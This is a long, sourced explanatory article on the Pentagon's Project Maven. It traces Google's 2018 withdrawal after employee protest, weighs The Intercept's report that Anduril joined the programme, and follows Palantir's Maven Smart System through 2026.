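# Anduril Industries' reported work on Project Maven after Google's withdrawal

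## Project Maven and the protest inside Google

In March 2019 the news site The Intercept reported, based on documents it had seen, that Anduril Industries had begun work in 2018 on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using artificial intelligence on drone video. Anduril was a young defence company backed by Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm. The report drew notice because Google had announced in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, that it would not renew its Maven contract. People have often claimed since the report that Anduril replaced Google. Judging that claim requires knowing what Google was doing for Maven and when it stopped.

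### Why the Pentagon started Maven

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wrote that the department had to use machine learning more, and sooner, to stay ahead of increasingly capable adversaries. The team's first task was limited to software that would help process video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS).

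Allen (2017), an analyst at a Washington think tank, wrote that December that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day and that a team working around the clock got through only a fraction of it. Team members spent much of their time counting cars or people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Nobody ever looked at most of the footage. Experts from industry and universities had advised the department to begin with a problem that was rich in data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Drone video was rich in data, but Google's employees and managers would later argue about whether lives were at stake.

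According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Work had already seen a demonstration in which a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a particular object came into view. The project's planners had paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train the model on unclassified drone video. The demonstration was enough to win approval. Six people ran the project at first, none of them an expert in AI, and Allen put its cost at about $70 million.

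The system they built relied on computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images or video. Such software learns from examples, so people first had to mark objects in stored footage by hand. They labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets and hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. They needed many images because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, at a lower resolution, or in a crowded street. Engineers then trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable weights, by changing the weights until its labels matched the human ones. On new video, the trained network draws a box around whatever it classes as a person, a vehicle or a weapon, and an analyst reviews the box.

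The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* reports on a talk that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, gave in the summer of 2017. Cukor said the initial list had 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He added that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

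### The first deployment

The team met its deadline. In early December 2017, a little over six months after the money arrived, analysts were using the first algorithms on real missions. Allen called this success "frankly incredible" and wrote that the users were full of praise.

Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people for her book and spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year, gives a different account. The team sent the software to Somalia, where, in Kraus's summary, the special operators found it useless and disconnected it. Manson explained why to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so it could detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next. As a result, its markings flickered on and off over the video analysts were trying to watch. The software also marked everything it could, wanted or not, and fitted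 badly with older military systems.

Maven then sent someone who knew the work of watching drone footage to sit with the analysts and change how the detections appeared. One choice was whether to mark detections with a hollow box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder. The operators began to use the software again, and during a live raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had noticed. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong. That figure doesn't include the people and vehicles the software missed.

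Allen wrote within three weeks of Maven's first use. Manson's version deserves more weight because she had years of hindsight and the memories of Maven's own staff, who had little reason to make their work look worse than it was. The accounts differ even on where Maven was first used. Allen and the Pentagon spoke at the time of the Middle East and the fight against ISIS, whereas Manson says the team picked Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people.

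### Google's contract

Cukor had wanted Google from the beginning. According to Manson, he tried DeepMind, the company's London laboratory, and then its research group Google Brain, both without success, before reaching a deal with Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power and was looking for customers. In September 2017, Google Cloud signed on for 18 months to produce computer vision algorithms that would find and classify objects in drone video. It also agreed to build what Manson calls a kind of "Google Earth for war", a digital map that would show operators those detections alongside other intelligence. Cukor later turned to the data company Palantir for the map.

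Google worked on Project Maven through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, and had no direct contract with the Pentagon. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) pointed out that this arrangement hid Google's part from the public. The secrecy was deliberate. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) prints messages from September 2017 in which Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, told colleagues that neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Black expected the news to get out eventually and suggested releasing it on Google's own terms, but Google made no announcement. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, was more worried than Black and called the subject "red meat to the media".

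Those emails gave larger sums than employees heard. Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, told a staff meeting after the news broke that the contract was "only" for $9 million. Black had put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over the 18 months, and had added that as the programme grew, spending "is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took the $250 million for revenue that Google expected to earn, but Black may have meant the Pentagon's planned spending on all of Maven. That reading better fits a later Department of Defense budget document, which put the entire programme at about $221 million for the 2020 fiscal year. On either reading, Google's managers were thinking of something much bigger than a $9 million pilot. Black tied the deal to the Pentagon's planned move to cloud computing, for which a contract worth $10 billion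 over ten years was about to go out to tender, and described the faster security clearance that came with Maven as "priceless".

Google worked closely with the military on the project, according to an internal timeline. In October 2017 a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the Air Force analysts who would start testing the product the following June. The engineers were working with the military on the user interface, detection, classification and some tracking, and were considering how to handle harder cases.

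### The protest

Word of the project spread on an internal mailing list in late February 2018. On 6 March, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, by Conger and Cameron, made it public on the technology site Gizmodo, and The Intercept reported ECS Federal's role the same day. A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was supplying open-source TensorFlow tools, its free machine-learning software, for recognising objects in unclassified data, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". The statement left out that Google was also producing algorithms for the military and designing a display for its operators.

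BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that a group of engineers, whom colleagues called the "Group of Nine", had already refused to help with Google's government business. They would not build an air gap, a feature that cuts computers off from outside networks, and Google's top technical executive then agreed to postpone it. Current and former employees described this refusal as a catalyst for the larger protest.

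The larger protest was a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. By 4 April more than 3,100 employees had signed it, including dozens of senior engineers, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). Gizmodo (2018) counted nearly 4,000 signatures in May. The total had passed 4,000 by 2 June, according to a Bloomberg story that Fortune ran as *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Four days later Jacobin (2018), a left-wing magazine, put it at nearly 5,000. Jacobin also reported "dozens" of resignations, but a figure of around a dozen is safer. Gizmodo, whose reporter had talked to several of the people leaving, counted about a dozen in May, and Bloomberg counted at least a dozen in June.

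The employees who resigned gave Gizmodo several reasons. Some thought that humans, not algorithms, should do work that could kill someone, or that Google should stay out of military work. Others had lost confidence in their managers, who had promised an update on an ethics policy within weeks but had not delivered the policy by May. One said the company should have settled the ethical questions before it signed the contract.

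### The letter and the reply

The signatories asked Google to cancel the project immediately and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* includes the full text of their letter. Their best argument was a response to Greene, who had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only a few direct uses, and that once Google delivered the system, its military customer could easily use it for the tasks Greene had excluded. They argued that a company that knows this when it signs cannot transfer the moral responsibility to its customer.

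The signatories also argued that the contract would put Google alongside firms such as Palantir and Raytheon, damaging its name and its ability to recruit. Billions of people trusted the company with their data, and it hired engineers partly on the strength of its motto, "don't be evil". The signatories did not think it mattered that Amazon and Microsoft were also taking part. This is a sound reason for Google to be careful, but it does not apply to a company that was founded to sell to the armed forces and hires people who want to do so. The argument about responsibility for later use still applies to such a company.

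Google defended the work in an April statement, saying that its software flagged images for a human to review and that the purpose was to save lives and spare people "highly tedious work". Refusing might not have changed much, because, as Gizmodo noted, if Google was supplying only open-source software, the military could keep using it without Google's help.

The claim that the work was "non-offensive" is the weakest part of this defence, and on this point the signatories' view of the programme was more accurate than their managers' description. The Pentagon had announced in 2017 that intelligence analysts were using Maven for drone strikes on ISIS, as The Intercept reported on the day the contract came to light. Allen, an admirer of the project, wrote that drone video can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be a lawful target. Manson told Hendrix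 that, despite officials' public statements, she could trace an intention to use Maven for targeting.

The claim about saving lives is harder to settle. Better identification could keep an operator from firing on civilians. A member of the Maven team has blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a mistaken American strike during the withdrawal from Kabul, arguing that the resistance delayed the use of AI on drone video, but nobody can test that. One of the Google engineers who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people who promise to save lives this way seldom explain how. The software's early detections had been wrong more often than right, so in the spring of 2018 the promise depended mostly on how Maven might improve.

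### The decision of June 2018

Greene announced the decision on Friday 1 June 2018, at a weekly meeting of the cloud division. She told staff that the contract had always been for 18 months, that it would end in March 2019, and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes Gizmodo's account of the meeting, in which Greene said Google would not choose the project today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Nothing in the reported remarks suggests that management agreed with the letter, and The Intercept reported the same day that Google had made no commitment to turn down other military AI contracts.

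Google published the promised policy, its AI Principles, on 7 June. It pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury, or for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge was narrower than the ban on all warfare technology that the employees had asked for, and it would not clearly have excluded Maven, since the main purpose of software that labels objects for an analyst is arguably not injury. Google dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance less than seven years later. Fortune (2026) reports that by 2026 the company had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks.

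Google also refused the demand to cancel the contract immediately. On the day Google published its AI Principles, Greene (2018) wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company "honors its contracts" and was working with its customer to fulfil its obligations. The Intercept (2019) nonetheless called the decision to let the contract lapse a major concession to the workers. Maven kept growing and reached more than 60 sites in 2018. At least eight were in Afghanistan, where Google's algorithms supported the programme until the contract ended in March 2019. Anduril had started work on Maven in 2018, so the programme used both companies for some months.

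## What The Intercept reported about Anduril's work

Almost all the public evidence of Anduril's part in Maven comes from one article in The Intercept, Lee Fang's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump’s Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters Wins* (9 March 2019). Anduril was then less than two years old.

### The company

Palmer Luckey, Trae Stephens, Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen founded Anduril in 2017. Luckey developed the Oculus Rift, a virtual-reality headset, at 17 and sold the business to Facebook four years later for more than $2 billion. He left Facebook in early 2017. Stephens was a former intelligence official who worked at Founders Fund. According to the magazine Arena, Luckey and Stephens had discussed for several years a firm that would develop defence products without waiting for the Pentagon to commission them, then sell them off the shelf.

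Another partner at Founders Fund provided the first funding. Thiel had also backed Palantir, and Anduril recruited heavily from Palantir's staff. Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* describes Stephens, Grimm and Schimpf as former Palantir engineers and Chen as a former product lead at Oculus. Schimpf became chief executive and Stephens chairman. In May 2018 Anduril hired another Palantir executive, Matt Steckman, who later ran corporate and government affairs.

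A Maven contract was news because most of what outsiders knew about Anduril's early business concerned border and base security. The company had tested a surveillance system on the Mexican border and acknowledged perimeter work at two Marine Corps bases. Scott Sanders, an early employee, told Asplund in *Scott Sanders, chief growth officer at Forterra, on the defense tech startup* that Anduril's first defence contract came from the Marine Corps about a year after the founding and was worth $12.5 million. Anduril also paid a Washington lobbying firm $290,000 in 2018. The filings list two subjects, neither closely related to drone video: border-security spending and the use of AI for "military force protection", which means guarding troops and bases.

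### What Fang reported

Fang reported that Anduril had a Maven contract that began in 2018, citing documents The Intercept had viewed. According to the same documents, Anduril was also supporting the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread AI across the armed services. Fang did not explain what that support involved.

He then described a virtual-reality project in which Anduril was using Lattice, its main software product, to give soldiers a virtual view of the front lines. Soldiers could use this view to identify potential targets and direct unmanned vehicles into combat. The documents indicated that the company had finished the first phase of this research and that there were "initial plans" to use the system in the war in Afghanistan.

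A project like this would have suited Anduril. Luckey told Fortune (2024) that he had wanted to combine Lattice with a headset from the beginning, and that the idea was in the deck the founders showed investors in 2017. His recollection makes Fang's description more believable, but it doesn't show that Maven paid for the research. Fortune was writing about a headset Luckey wanted to build in 2024, which it presented as a new project.

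### How Lattice works

Lattice is sensor-fusion software. Luckey explained in November 2018 at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that it combines data from many different sensors into a 3D model of everything happening across a large area. It then runs "predictive analytics" on the model, attaches metadata to the objects in it, picks out whatever is relevant and sends that to people in the field.

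In Defense & Aerospace Report's *Anduril's Luckey on His New Company, Defense Innovation* (2018), an interview from the same month, Luckey said the metadata are labels showing where all the people, cars and drones are, and that the software also predicts what those people and machines will do in the near future. It can send the results to mobile devices, command centres or displays in front of soldiers' eyes, so that troops know where the threats and their allies are. Fang used the term "virtual reality" throughout, which strictly means a display that replaces the user's view. A display that adds labels to what a soldier sees is augmented reality, and it is unclear which kind the documents described.

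The sensors sit on towers and small helicopter drones. Sanders told Asplund that the towers sensed in much the same way as an earlier Boeing border system, which had used radars and cameras. The difference was that Anduril could put a graphics processor, a chip well suited to running neural networks, in a box. The helicopters also carry their own computers. Luckey said an operator gives them a task rather than steering them, such as finding all the white cars in a place or reporting when a person crosses a perimeter. They can continue the task if an enemy jams the radio link.

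In a 10-week trial, Anduril used Lattice to watch a stretch of land along the Rio Grande Valley in Texas for US Customs and Border Protection. Lattice picked out people crossing the border, and agents in the field went to stop them. The system reportedly helped the government find and apprehend 55 people, or five to six a week. The Intercept gave no figures for false alarms or for people the system missed, so the 55 arrests are little evidence of the system's accuracy.

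The trial was also much easier than the job Fang described in Afghanistan. On the border, Lattice watched a known strip of land where almost any person on foot might interest an agent. A soldier choosing targets has to know whether the person in the model is a fighter or a civilian, and the label "person" doesn't distinguish them. Luckey told the Lisbon audience that soldiers would become "superheroes" with "perfect omniscience over their area of operations", and that they would probably operate weapons from far away rather than carry them. In the other interview he said this was 20 or 30 years away and called the soldiers of that time "intelligent human target designators".

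### What the article leaves open

The Intercept viewed the documents but did not publish them, and Fang did not say who had written them. They may have been Pentagon contract papers or Anduril's own account of its work for customers or investors. Authorship matters most for the claim about Afghanistan, because a company can write "initial plans" into a proposal before any commander has agreed to them. Fang also did not give the contract's value, name the contracting office or list the tasks.

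It is uncertain whether the virtual-reality project was the Maven contract. Only the line beneath the headline explicitly connects the two, saying that Luckey is deploying headsets "for real battles through the military's Project Maven initiative". That line also describes a deployment already under way, whereas the article describes "initial plans". Fang reported the Maven contract and the support for the JAIC, then described the virtual-reality research a few paragraphs later without naming the customer. He probably understood the research to be the Maven work, since he gave no other account of what the contract was for, but the JAIC or another military office could have been paying for it.

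Fang's phrase "a contract with the Pentagon" could mean that Anduril was a prime contractor, which holds its contract directly with the government, or that it worked through another firm as a subcontractor. In the same article, he wrote that Google had "signed a contract with the Defense Department", although Google had worked through ECS Federal.

Fang saw a hint of the Maven work in Luckey's remarks in Lisbon. After saying that Anduril had equipment at several military bases and in multiple spots along the border, Luckey added, "We're deployed around some other infrastructure I can't talk about." This is weak evidence, because Anduril's business was guarding sites and the sentence most naturally means that it was guarding another one. A research project that had only finished its first phase would not be "deployed around" infrastructure.

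Anduril and the Pentagon did not respond to Fang's requests for comment. We can infer little from their silence, since Google's Maven agreement had restricted publicity and Anduril may have accepted similar terms. The contract's existence is the best-supported part of the story, while the details of the work are much less certain. Fang attributed the contract directly to the documents, and The Intercept had already obtained internal Google emails about Maven, so it had good sources on the programme.

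### Later statements and contract records

Near the end of the Defense & Aerospace Report interview, which took place before Fang's article appeared, the editor brought up Google and Maven and asked Luckey how the government should deal with global technology companies. Luckey answered that a company hoping to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in China could not be relied on to put the American military first. The editor did not ask about Anduril's contracts, and Luckey neither mentioned nor denied any Anduril work on Maven, though by Fang's account it had already started.

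Stephens and Steckman didn't mention Maven when they spoke for almost an hour on Acquisition Talk's *The next generation of defense primes with Matt Steckman and Trae Stephens*, recorded after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They discussed submarines for Australia, defences against drones for American special forces, and a surveillance drone that Anduril had sent to Ukraine. Steckman then gave AI for drone surveillance, Maven's original task, as an example of technology that wasn't yet available at scale, and said the United States would send it to the Ukrainians if it were. That was an obvious place to mention Anduril's own experience with Maven. Steckman had joined the company in 2018 and dealt with its government business, so he probably knew about the contract. He may not have been free to discuss it, or it may have been too small or brief to be worth mentioning.

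Manson interviewed many of Maven's staff for her book. Kraus's long review of it names Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University among the organisations involved with Maven, but not Anduril. A review omits most of what is in a book, so this suggests only that Anduril was not prominent in Manson's history. Kraus also writes that in 2018 Cukor began working with "a few organizations", including Palantir and the Johns Hopkins laboratory, on a display built specifically for Maven's data. A 3D view of the battlefield could have been part of that display, and the year matches, but nothing else connects Anduril to the effort.

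The official records don't name Anduril either. According to the Defense Department inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), Maven and the Army's contracting command made five awards between September 2018 and February 2020. Three were contracts with ECS Federal, code-named Pavement, Kubera and Bronze. The others were a contract with MORSE Corporation and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University and its academic partners.

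This makes it unlikely that Anduril held a prime contract from that office in those months, but it could have started before September 2018 or worked as a subcontractor. The inspector general's list doesn't include subcontractors. Some Maven work also ran through other contracts. *Easy as PAI* (Poulson, 2021), for example, describes a prime award to the consulting firm Booz Allen that involved Maven and is not among the inspector general's five.

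Jack Poulson runs Tech Inquiry, a group that traces government contracts, and his reports are the best public source on Maven's subcontractors. His 2021 report used prime contractors' disclosures of their payments to other firms. His summary lists Anduril as a subcontractor on a Navy and Air Force contract involving an armed robotic vehicle and a robot dog. The firms he names under ECS Federal's Maven contract include Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir, the start-up Rebellion Defense, and Clarifai, which supplied facial recognition. Since Poulson's method found Anduril on another contract, its absence from the Maven firms is some evidence that it was not a subcontractor under ECS Federal.

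Kubera is the most important of these contracts for establishing whether Anduril worked on Project Maven, because its number dates it to the 2018 fiscal year, whereas Pavement's dates it to 2020. *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven* (Poulson, 2022) lists 23 subcontractors on Kubera, ranging from Raytheon and Northrop Grumman to small AI companies. Anduril is not one of them, but the list ends with an ellipsis, so it is not complete. Bronze was also not among the three ECS Federal contracts that Poulson had examined in 2021, which were Kubera, Pavement and a later contract, Avalanche.

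### Why so few records are public

Ordinarily a reporter could request the contract from the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. When The Intercept tried this in 2018 for Google's work on Maven, the department found 5,000 pages and withheld all of them. It cited Exemption 3, which lets an agency withhold records that another law protects. Here, that law covers "critical infrastructure security information", a category Congress wrote largely with things like explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines in mind.

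Lisa Hershman, a senior Pentagon official, justified the decision in a December 2018 memo, arguing that information about Maven, "individually or in the aggregate", would help an adversary find weaknesses in how the department developed and used AI. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that 5,000 pages contained nothing the department could release. The request concerned Google, but Hershman's reasoning would apply equally to Anduril's papers. Kraus reports that Maven has been exempt from such requests for years and that its budget is classified.

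Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the department had also deleted public entries for about $200 million of contracts, including the $142 million Pavement contract. A defence official cited two provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing. One allows officials to keep a contract out of the public database if the information is classified or if listing it would compromise national security. The other applies to agencies that are not subject to the rulebook. The official would not say which agency this meant, or whether national security was the reason.

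These deletions can't explain why Anduril is missing from Poulson's lists, because he compiled them earlier and kept copies of the erased entries. But the provisions would also allow the department to leave a contract out from the start.

Some contracts never appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site, because officials make them under "other transaction authority", which bypasses the usual contracting rules. Poulson notes that these deals appear only in an older, less convenient database. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, did much to expand their use, and Luckey has credited it with showing that a firm like Anduril could work with the government at all. If Anduril's Maven contract was one of these deals, a search of USASpending.gov would have missed it, but no one has produced evidence that it was.

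Because so little is on record, later writers have filled in the details themselves. Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract*, a summary published two days after Fang's article, says there are no specifics about what the contract would entail, but its headline applies a description of Maven as a whole to Anduril's contract. One popular online account of Maven's contractors goes further and says that Anduril joined in 2018 to supply its sensor-fusion platform and "edge hardware" for capturing data. Edge hardware means computers that process data where the sensors collect it, such as those in Anduril's helicopters. The account cites only Fang's article for this claim, but that article mentions Lattice's ground and drone sensors without reporting that Anduril supplied any hardware to Maven. The writer probably assumed that the contract was for Anduril's usual products.

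## Where Google's share of the work went

The dates alone don't settle whether Anduril took over from Google. Anduril reportedly started work on Maven in 2018 and Google stayed until March 2019, so they overlapped for about three months or longer. Anduril could still have replaced Google, because Greene announced in June 2018 that Google would leave, which gave the Pentagon nine months to bring in other suppliers. Palantir, which did take over part of Google's work, also started before Google's contract ended. It is more useful to ask who took on each of Google's two tasks, the vision algorithms and the map that would display their results.

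### The algorithms

In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote in an email obtained by The Intercept that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work Google had been doing under what he called its "image-recognition contract". He said the new company would run some of its workloads on "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform", meaning rented computing power rather than Google's AI products, and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the company. A Google spokesperson would only repeat parts of the email, so it remained unclear which workloads Google's servers would support and what Google would earn from them.

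Walker's email may have helped spread the claim about Anduril. It established that Google had a successor, and Fang named Anduril as a Maven contractor at about the same time. But The Intercept's article on the email does not mention Anduril.

Kraus reports that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after Google's contract ended in March 2019, while a different company maintained them. In early 2020 Apple bought that company and ended its Maven work. Kraus does not name the company, but it was almost certainly Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up. The Information's *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on ‘Project Maven’ After Acquisition* (2020) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Xnor.ai had been working on Maven and that Apple ended the work after buying the company. Reisinger (2020), in *Apple buys artificial intelligence startup Xnor.ai*, reported the purchase on 15 January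 and put the price at about $200 million.

The Information did not report what Xnor.ai was doing for Maven, so the identification depends on matching the two accounts. It would be wrong only if Apple had bought a second Maven contractor at about the same time. Xnor.ai was also a plausible choice. The technology site GeekWire described identifying objects in images as one of the main uses of its software, which ran on small devices instead of in a data centre. Manson told Hendrix that Maven had been trying from the beginning to put AI on the drones themselves, which requires software that can run on such devices.

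Xnor.ai was probably also the unnamed company in Walker's email, though nobody has confirmed this. Walker and Kraus both describe a firm taking over Google's image recognition when the contract ended. Anduril can't be the company Kraus describes, because Apple never bought it.

Google was never Maven's only source of algorithms. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors about how the programme bought its software. ECS Federal brought companies in and dropped them as needed, and the work ran in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback. The programme sometimes gave several companies the same task to compare their approaches, and more than one company supplied computer vision algorithms. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies took part between 2018 and 2023, and some interviewees thought the number was as high as 70.

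Kraus writes that Microsoft and Amazon "were happy to take its place" after Google left. Both companies did work for Maven, and *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, says they still do. But Kraus also lists Microsoft, with Google, among the companies that Cukor recruited at the start. Maven had so many suppliers that a company could have joined in 2018 without replacing another.

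### The display

Google's other task, the user interface, is easier to trace. After the company decided not to renew, Cukor phoned Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and flew out to make his pitch. According to Manson's account to Hendrix, he wanted Palantir to build a single screen on which an operator could see every intelligence feed. Cukor knew Palantir's software well, having helped introduce it in Afghanistan in 2011. It gained 250 users there within eight weeks and at one point showed that American forces had raided the same location at least 20 times.

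Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data, not merely put an attractive interface on other companies' work. Cukor persuaded the company, and over six months it developed a pilot in competition with other organisations, some of which dropped out. Kraus names Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory as one of the competitors. Palantir's prototype largely won and became the Maven Smart System.

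The competition may have been uneven. Manson believes Cukor always expected Palantir to win, and she found that he spent hours at the company on Friday nights. Some people accused him of favouring Palantir, which he strongly denies. Manson understands that no complaint was ever upheld.

Palantir badly needed the work because, according to Manson, it was losing its place at the Pentagon before Maven hired it, though she was told that it earned little from the programme in the early days. It began as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, as Google had. Probasco reports that it later became a prime contractor alongside ECS, once it was the main supplier of the interface and the software that moves a task from one person to the next.

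Palantir's role became public in December 2019. AI News (2019), relaying a report by Becky Peterson of Business Insider, reported that Palantir had taken on the Maven contract that Google gave up. Peterson wrote that Palantir was building AI to analyse drone video and that its staff called the project "Tron", after the 1982 film.

AI News correctly reported that Palantir had taken over work from Google, and Manson's later interviews support this. But it wrongly treated Maven as one contract that passed from one company to another. In December 2019 a different company was still maintaining Google's algorithms, so Palantir had taken over the display but not all of Google's work. Peterson's description of AI that analyses video sounds more like the algorithms, but Palantir had insisted on doing data analysis as well as the interface, so the description may be accurate, though incomplete. AI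 News also misdescribed the technology, calling Maven software for tracking drones when it tracks what drones film.

Fang named Anduril nine months before Business Insider broke the news about Palantir, so for most of 2019 anyone looking for Google's successor would have found Anduril's name first. Thiel co-founded Palantir and his venture firm backed Anduril, which made the two companies easier to confuse.

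### Where Anduril might fit

Of Google's two tasks, the display is closer to the virtual view of the front lines that Fang described. The timing also fits, since Cukor's competition started after Google's announcement in June 2018 and lasted about six months, and Anduril had reportedly finished the first phase of its research by March 2019.

Cukor wanted a screen for people working with many intelligence feeds, whereas Anduril's system was also meant to let soldiers direct unmanned vehicles. The accounts of Google's contract describe nothing like that, so Anduril may have been doing something new for Maven.

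None of the accounts of the competition names Anduril, though Manson did not tell Hendrix which companies dropped out. Probasco writes that the programme at times had two developers working on the interface, but she doesn't identify them. She names about a dozen of the companies that ECS Federal brought in, and Anduril isn't among them. This is weak evidence that Anduril wasn't involved, because she took those names from a contract whose number dates it to the 2021 fiscal year. A company that worked on Maven only in 2018 and 2019 would not appear there.

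Anduril could have been one of the competitors that dropped out, but that would mean it competed for part of Google's work and lost. Even on this reading, the most favourable to the popular claim, Palantir got the display.

The claim still appears in reference works. A copy of Wikipedia's article on *Project Maven* lists Anduril among the "follow-on integrators" that supported the programme after Google, together with Palantir, Amazon and the AI company Anthropic. An integrator is a firm that makes other companies' software work together. ECS Federal did this for Maven, and Palantir now does it for the Maven Smart System. Fang did not report that Anduril did any integration work.

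### What the display became

The Maven Smart System came to do far more than the map that Google had agreed to build. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Computer vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and mark them with a yellow box. The user selects a target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranked by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this had previously taken eight or nine separate systems.

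Probasco reports that, in exercises, about 20 people in the corps used the system to match the performance of the most efficient American targeting cell of the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The study was carried out in partnership with the corps and compares exercises with a real war, which is harder.

Palantir's contracts grew with the system. Poulson (2023) reported in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that the Pentagon published a notice in May 2023 naming Palantir as the only suitable supplier for a $13 million purchase. A year later, Palantir won a five-year contract, which CDO Magazine (2024) valued at $480 million. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct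 American military operations in a region or of a particular kind.

In May 2025 the department raised the contract's ceiling, the most the government may spend under it, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Palantir will not necessarily receive that much. Sources differ on what the increase covered. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, treats it as money for the Maven Smart System. But CSIS says it applied to Palantir's wider Maven contract, and that the department added the Maven Smart System to that contract in the autumn.

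The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, as saying the number had risen from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. On 1 October the Marine Corps made accounts available to all authorised personnel in the commands its licence covers. NATO acquired its own version in 2025, and Poland signed a contract for the software in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

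### The order to make it permanent

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. A program of record is a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Before the order, the department had paid for the system largely through temporary and experimental arrangements. Feinberg wrote that the change would provide "stable funding and resourcing", as quoted by the news site DefenseScoop (2026).

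In 2022 the Pentagon divided Maven between two offices, roughly along the lines of Google's old tasks. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, took over the production of computer vision models, and its part of Maven was already a program of record by 2024. The Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences, and Feinberg's order gave that office full oversight of the system.

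It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline, which DefenseScoop had called ambitious. Harper restated the deadline on 22 September without reporting that the change had happened, and Vincent's article on the Marine Corps accounts, published three weeks after the deadline, does not mention the change. Prior (2026) wrote in a short stock-market item on 8 October that the department "has designated" the system a program of record, but he cited no document and may only have been restating Feinberg's order. The department has at least planned for the change, since its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related battle management platform.

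### Anduril and the Maven Smart System

Anduril's first well-documented link to the Maven Smart System dates from December 2024, when Anduril and Palantir announced a consortium to supply the government with AI for national security. They wrote that most of the useful data from military sensors, vehicles and weapons was going to waste because nobody kept it for training AI. Anduril's Lattice software, which controls machines in the field, would collect this data there and send it to secure government storage. Palantir's software would then label and prepare the data, and developers would train new models on it. The military would run those models through Lattice and the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to plan and direct operations.

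This was a sales announcement, so its claims need some caution. The companies said the combined platform was "already in place and in use" for their own purposes and on government contracts, but they did not identify the contracts, so it is hard to tell how much the military was using Lattice and the Maven Smart System together.

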